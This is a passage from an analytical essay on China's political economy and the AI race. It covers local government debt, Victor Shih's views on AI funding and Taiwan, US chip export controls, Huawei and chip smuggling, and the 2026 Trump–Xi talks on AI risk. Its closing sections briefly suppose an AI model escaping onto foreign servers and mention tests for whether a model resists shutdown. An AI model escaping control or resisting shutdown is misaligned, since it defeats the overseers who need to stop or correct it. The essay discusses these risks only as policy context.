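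The distinction matters for AI because a hedge fund could pay for DeepSeek, but state money is harder to replace in the chip industry, which needs factories that may lose money for a decade. Kroeber's safeguards are also weakest in chips, since a chipmaker can sell a mediocre product if its customers have few foreign alternatives.

### How much the government owes

Local governments kept much of the revenue they raised until 1994, when the central government took over the most lucrative tax. It now returns part of the money with conditions. Land sales gave local officials some independence until the property market collapsed. They also borrowed through local government financing vehicles, companies they set up to raise money outside the official budget.

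Kroeber told Patel that this began as a sensible policy. In the early 2000s the China Development Bank lent against the future value of land, and the new roads and housing raised that value. After the 2008 financial crisis, commercial banks joined in with much looser standards.

Shih says kickbacks give officials another motive to build too much. An official who approves a billion-dollar railway might collect $100 million in kickbacks and pass half to his superior, which improves his chances of promotion. Shih also attributes the borrowing to Beijing, which orders projects and then lets local officials borrow for them instead of funding them itself.

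He estimated local debt at 120–140% of GDP and total government debt at close to 200%. The table compares these figures with the IMF's estimates for 2025.

| Debt, as a share of GDP | Shih | IMF |
|---|---|---|
| Central government | 60–70% | 29.3% |
| Local governments, official | Within the local total | 39.1% |
| Local financing vehicles | Within the local total | 50.9% |
| Government investment funds | Not listed separately | 7.3% |
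| All local debt | 120–140% | 90.0%, without the funds |
| Total | Near 200% | 126.6% |

Shih's figure for the central government is actually the official figure for central and local governments combined. The first two IMF rows add up to 68.4%, and Yicai's *China's Government Debt Hits USD13.9 Trillion in 2025* puts official government debt at about 68.5%. If his local total also includes official local debt, as it presumably does, he has counted about 39 percentage points twice. Using the IMF's central government figure instead lowers his total to roughly 150–170%.

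That is still well above the IMF's estimate. The IMF counts only financing vehicles with listed bonds, which may explain part of the gap. Better data would help, but Beijing has barred most foreign analysts from the Wind financial database since May 2023, according to the Atlantic Council's *Beijing extends and pretends*.

Kroeber also suspected double counting, and thought government debt was probably under 100% of GDP. He reasoned that China's total debt, public and private, is about 300% of GDP, so if the government owed 200%, households and companies would owe only 100%. The IMF finds that they owe about 186%, not counting the financing vehicles, so Shih's 200% cannot be right unless total debt is far higher than anyone reports. But Kroeber's own estimate is quickly becoming outdated. On a narrower IMF measure, which counts about two-thirds of the vehicles' debt, the government owed 90%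 of GDP in 2024 and 99% in 2025, and is forecast to owe 107% in 2026.

Kroeber thinks China can manage its debt, whatever the exact total. The debt is in China's own currency, and its banks and industrial companies do not own each other's shares as Japan's did before its crash. China escaped a pile of bad loans in the late 1990s through growth and inflation, and he thinks stronger consumer demand could do the same over a decade or two. Until then, he expects the debt to slow growth. Shih agrees that it will. He would cut spending on defence and much of industrial policy and use the savings for welfare and debt repayment, but he does not expect Beijing to do so.

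### Will AI get the money anyway?

Shih told Patel that AI would be funded "regardless of the local debt situation" because it is a high priority for Xi. He said some teachers and civil servants already go unpaid for four or five months of the year while the state continues to fund defence and technology. He had some sympathy for the spending on chips, since American restrictions give China a reason to make its own.

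The evidence since then mostly supports him. The third round of the national chip fund, set up in May 2024, has 344 billion yuan, and in January 2025 it helped start a 60-billion-yuan fund for AI. The IMF estimates that extra spending by government investment funds and special construction funds rose from 290 billion yuan in 2023 to 746 billion in 2025, while infrastructure spending by the indebted financing vehicles fell from 7.6 trillion yuan to 7.1 trillion. The investment and construction funds also pay for things other than AI, so the figures are better evidence of a shift in priorities than of the size of the AI budget.

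Bank credit has also moved toward technology companies. More than 307,000 small and medium-sized technology companies had loans by September 2026, and the average interest rate on new business loans was about 2.9% that October, according to Xinhua's *China's yuan loans grow 11.42 trln yuan in first 10 months* (2026).

But debt limits what local officials can do. The *Annual Consultation Report China 2025* (2026) from AMRO, a regional economic research office in Singapore, found that weak revenue and stricter borrowing rules had made many local governments cautious, especially lower-ranking ones. Beijing has also begun to phase out local subsidies in some industries to stop ruinous price competition. A poor city may well have to give up its AI park, but this would do little harm to the leading laboratories and chipmakers, which can draw on national funds and on richer places such as Shanghai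 and Guangdong. Shih said that Zhejiang, where DeepSeek is based, has heavy debts but can still service them.

### If officials stop fearing Beijing

The system depends on savers keeping their money in China, and Shih thinks a sudden succession could lead to money leaving. He gave the example of a billionaire who invents an order for a million Rolex watches and asks permission to send a billion dollars abroad to pay for it. Today the official would refuse, because he would expect to be in jail within a week if he approved it. If Xi died and nobody seemed to be in charge, the official might decide that a $100 million bribe was worth the risk.

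Shih said China's foreign reserves, which the central bank could sell to support the currency, were less than 5% of the money supply. The ratio was higher, at about 7% in October 2025. Reserves that month were $3.34 trillion, according to the State Administration of Foreign Exchange, or SAFE (2025). Xinhua's *China's yuan loans grow 14.97t yuan in first 10 months* (2025) reported a money supply of 335.13 trillion yuan, or about $47.2 trillion at Xinhua's exchange rate. The ratio is about 6.4% using SAFE's (2026) figure of $3.42 trillion in reserves for June 2026 and a money supply of 359.06 trillion yuan.

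The correction barely changes Shih's argument. If people tried to move 10% of that money abroad, the total would be more than $5 trillion, far more than the reserves. He thought Beijing might then have to raise interest rates to around 20%, which would bankrupt many companies.

Large sums left China in 2025, but its foreign reserves still grew because the trade surplus brought in more. The crisis Shih describes would therefore take larger outflows, with capital controls failing for long enough that people rushed to move their money out. A new leader could probably prevent this by quickly jailing a few officials.

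### The economy in 2040

Shih told Patel that if AI made no difference, China's economy would be 100% to 120% of the size of America's in 2040, up from around 70% in 2025. He expected trade barriers to hold back exports and debt to rule out a big boost to consumption. He said China could win most of the markets in Latin America, Africa and the Middle East and still need Europe and North America.

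Shih's forecast is fairly optimistic given his own starting figure, though Patel called it bearish. China's economy would have to grow about 2.4 percentage points a year faster than America's to match its size by 2040, and about 3.7 points faster to reach 1.2 times its size. If America grew at 2%, China would need average growth of roughly 4.5% to 5.7%. The IMF expects China to grow 4.5% in 2026 and only 3.4% by 2030. A stronger yuan could make up some of the difference by raising the dollar value of China's output. Even the bottom of Shih's range looks hard to reach without that or a few weak years in America.

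## Export controls, the technology race and talks between Washington and Beijing

China's spending on AI and chips serves its rivalry with the United States. Shih told Patel that Xi cares a lot about technology, but only because of that rivalry, and that "he wants to win". Shih doubted that Xi grasps the intricacies. In Shih's view, Xi plainly knows what he is doing when he talks about controlling the Party or the army, but on economics he seems to be going through an adviser's talking points. Shih still thought Xi was better prepared than American leaders, because Xi hears from experts so often.

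Xi can fund a chip industry without knowing how a chip works. It is harder to decide whether Chinese AI companies should buy better American chips now or make do with Chinese ones, and the experts' advice on that question will depend on whom they work for.

### Taiwan

Shih thinks Xi is cautious, even though he wants to win. When Patel asked how likely China was to invade Taiwan this decade, Shih gave no number. He said Xi sincerely wants unification but in 12 years in power had only increased the pressure. Shih argued that Xi would have acted already if he wanted Taiwan regardless of the consequences. Patel suggested that Zero-Covid had been reckless, but Shih saw it as a cautious leader keeping a lockdown for too long.

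Patel's better objection was that Xi may be waiting until China can survive the aftermath. It could not have in 2015, but it has since invested in clean energy and its own chips. Shih agreed that China was stockpiling oil and grain and building landing craft. He accepted that Xi might have a threshold in mind, but thought outside events move it. The war in Ukraine probably raised it, because bad intelligence had helped make Putin wrongly confident of a quick victory.

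Because the threshold in Shih's argument can move, the argument can be used to explain either war or peace after the fact, so it is most useful as a guide to what to watch. In 2026 Trump called arms sales to Taiwan "a very good negotiating chip", and that September a White House review was still holding up a package worth more than $14 billion, according to the Heritage Foundation (2026). Doubts about American support make an attack on Taiwan less risky, but they may also make it less tempting to Xi if he thinks he can get what he wants by bargaining.

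Shih's argument also depends on Xi hearing bad news. Officers who fear a purge have a strong reason to tell him that an invasion would work, so even a cautious leader could repeat Putin's mistake.

### The captive market

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. In an interview with Xinhua, apparently from 2023 and excerpted in China Speakers Bureau's *Victor Shih*, Shih warned that the controls could backfire. He said Chinese buyers would have to turn to domestic chipmakers, and this "large captive market" could make those companies very capable competitors. He wanted flexibility for chips that are not cutting edge and have no bearing on national security, but he did not call for an end to the controls. Two years later he told Patel that neither China nor the United States needs to dominate every supply chain.

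The captive market has appeared. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said his company had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls, according to the Associated Press' *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). In the first half of 2026, Nvidia had 34% of the Chinese market for data-centre AI chips and Huawei had 28%, according to figures from the research firm IDC reported in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Chinese chipmakers together now have more than half, according to Li's *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (2026).

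Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). Chinese chipmakers put some of their new revenue into research, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei chairman thanks the US for supercharging China's semiconductor industry*, so a captive market could produce capable competitors.

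But Beijing as well as Washington now limits these buyers' choice of chips. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip one generation behind its best. By January, Chinese customers had reportedly ordered more than two million of them, about as much computing power as OpenAI has, according to the Institute for Progress (2026), a Washington think tank. David Feith, a former official in both Trump administrations, told a Senate committee in June that none had arrived by April. He argues for strict controls in *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026). In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still describing a "paucity of orders", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

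American licensing rules explain some of the delay, but they explain the missing orders less well, since the companies had wanted the chips in January. The Associated Press reported that by the time Trump relented, Beijing was encouraging companies to use domestic chips. Feith also suspects Chinese resistance, but says some buyers may be waiting for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips or already getting better chips through smuggling, remote access or purchases abroad. If Beijing did hold back the orders, it made much the same choice as it had with the mRNA vaccines.

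Shih had asked for flexibility on ordinary chips, and the H200 is a powerful AI chip, so his proposal remains untested. But permission to sell was not enough to win back the market once Huawei had customers and the Party's backing, and relaxing the rules again could fail for the same reason.

### How good are the competitors?

Shih expected very capable competitors to emerge, but so far Huawei is competitive mainly inside China. Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times more powerful than Huawei's best, according to Feith, and the gap could reach seventeen times by 2027. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* points out that, under Huawei's own plans, its 2026 chip would perform worse than the best one it already sold. This is probably because SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's chips, cannot buy the equipment it needs to move beyond an older production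 process.

Huawei is also a long way behind in quantity. Feith cites an estimate for 2026 that counts every chip by how much of a B300, Nvidia's flagship, it is worth. The United States would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s and Huawei between 62,000 and 160,000:

6,890,000 / 160,000 ≈ 43

6,890,000 / 62,000 ≈ 111

So American output would be 43 to 111 times Huawei's. Feith's source is the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?*, published in October 2025, so these figures are forecasts. They leave out the other Chinese chipmakers and everything China imports, smuggles or rents.

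Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips, while the competing Nvidia system has 72. White House officials reportedly found that the two performed equally well, and this influenced the decision to allow H200 sales, according to a letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025). CloudMatrix uses much more electricity, which China has plenty of, but China is short of chips. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that Huawei would not catch up even if it made two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, which the Council considered very generous assumptions.

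Shih gave no date for his forecast, so Huawei may yet prove him right. Li reports that Nvidia still dominates the training of the most advanced models.

### Chinese models, smuggled chips and rented ones

Chinese AI models are much closer to American ones than one would expect from the chip figures. As of December 2026, the best of them are some months behind the leading American models, and the best open-weight models are Chinese.

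Good engineering and American hardware are both part of the explanation. Feith cites an estimate that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s, a model released in 2022. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the computing power in China. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send restricted Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia. Feith also accuses Chinese laboratories of distillation, which means asking an American model huge numbers of questions and training their own models on its answers.

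Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, as Shih predicted. He told Patel that new data centres in the Gulf states would need customers willing to pay billions of dollars, and that the obvious customer was China. Much of this business has since gone to Southeast Asia. In May 2025 the Trump administration stopped enforcing a Biden-era rule without formally replacing it, which seems to have let some Chinese companies' subsidiaries in places like Malaysia buy Blackwell chips outright, Feith told the committee. The Commerce Department said a year later that such sales need a licence.

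In November 2026 Washington restricted Chinese companies' rental of computing power abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which oversees export controls, wanted to stop companies from getting around the existing limits through third countries, according to its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.) Data centres abroad now need a licence for advanced chips if they provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Sales of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, although many American-owned buyers are exempt.

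The rule came days after Huang resigned from Nvidia. Tang (2026) reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that he had faced scrutiny over his ties to a Chinese executive who once led Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. She wrote that data centres serving Chinese companies must now identify their end users. That should make renting harder to hide, but it does little about smuggling, since smugglers don't file reports.

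### Should the controls be tight?

Feith favors tight controls because companies with more computing power can train larger models and run more experiments, and computing power is what China lacks most. He rejects the idea that the controls created China's drive to make its own chips. China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and electric vehicles without comparable American restrictions, so he expects it to pursue self-reliance whatever Washington does, and argues that selling it chips in the meantime would only help its laboratories. Beijing's cool response to the H200 supports his view, since an offer of better chips did not weaken its commitment to Huawei.

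Exports could also leave American companies with fewer chips. The H200 uses the same scarce memory as Nvidia's newer B200. The Institute for Progress estimates that every 100,000 H200s made for China could delay about 75,000 B200s, assuming memory makers cannot increase production. That assumption becomes less realistic over time.

However, CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* argues that the controls cost American chipmakers revenue they need to develop their next products and shift it to their Chinese rivals. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* finds that the controls have made China's own effort more urgent and more unified. An earlier case is Huawei, which seemed headed for irreversible decline when the United States cut it off in 2019 but recovered by reducing its dependence on American technology, according to CSIS's *The Limits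 of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*.

Feith's own examples also support his opponents' case. China took over the solar panel and battery industries without an embargo to push it, so a captive market and Xi's personal attention might eventually let it do the same in chips, however much money the state wastes.

The captive-market argument is much weaker against controls on chipmaking equipment. Huawei can't use its customers' money to buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on a chip, if the Netherlands refuses to export them. Those machines are hard to copy, and the lack of them is a large part of the reason Huawei's chips have improved so slowly. Feith thinks equipment may be the most important issue, and complains that China still buys enormous amounts of less restricted machinery from Japanese, Dutch and American companies.

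The case for restricting chips themselves depends a lot on how long the contest lasts. If AI gives one side a decisive lead within a few years, a temporary Chinese shortage matters far more than Nvidia's lost sales. Over twenty years, Shih's worry about creating a strong competitor would matter more. The evidence up to 2026 supports strict equipment controls more clearly than strict chip limits, because Huawei has gained the customers but still can't make enough good chips for them.

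### Would a Party that wants brakes want to talk?

In his interview with Patel, Shih did not propose talks with the United States about the dangers of AI, but others could use his account of how the Party might stop an AI system to argue for such talks. If the Party wants to be able to stop a system, it should want to know how other people's systems have failed. It also has no way to switch off an American model that escapes onto Chinese servers, so it would benefit from early warning.

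As Shih describes it, the Party mainly fears losing power, which complicates talks with Washington. It would like help against AI that spreads subversive material, but no American president could easily offer that. It would also hate to admit a failure that made it look weak. Xi wants to win the AI race, so he will suspect that any American request for caution is meant to slow China down.

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December, with modest results on AI. The May summit in Beijing produced few major new deals of any kind, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026). Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, was more positive, saying the meeting had made dialogue on AI more practical. Apart from any interest in slowing AI, Beijing wanted talks to buy time and head off new tariffs and export controls, according to CSIS's *Unpacking President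 Trump’s Visit to China* (2026).

In Washington in September, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House said the leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, and the Chinese one still uses the term AI. Their sentences about the channel are otherwise almost identical, and neither defines an incident.

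That omission matters because the two sides may have different incidents in mind. According to the Chinese account cited in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), Xi told Trump that they could jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI. An American official would probably take this to mean cyberattacks or biological weapons. China's minister of state security, who had warned that same month about political rumours made with AI, could take it to include such rumours also.

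In September Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). By November Bessent expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models, The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing methods could be useful because a test for whether a model resists shutdown works the same way in either country. But it could also reveal how capable each side's models are, which gives both a reason to hold back.

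Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new export rule took effect. AsiaOne reported that Bessent said they had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". A missile-defence system that fires by itself would break the first of these standards but perhaps not the second. Udinmwen (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

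Trump also said he and Xi favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day he said he would not allow strong regulation of AI.

The new rule did not stop the meeting, so Washington can apparently tighten controls and talk about AI risk at the same time. Beijing's reasons for taking part are harder to know, because it would have agreed to all this whether it was worried about runaway AI or only wanted to preserve the trade truce.

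The incident channel will provide better evidence once one side has something embarrassing to report. Shih's theory suggests that the Chinese side may respond slowly, because a weak official would have to take an American warning to Xi, who might see it as a trick. But the warning would at least give that official some evidence to cite, as a good independent test would.

Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Agreeing there on what counts as an incident would do more good than issuing another statement about human control, because officials in both capitals would then know when they have to call each other.
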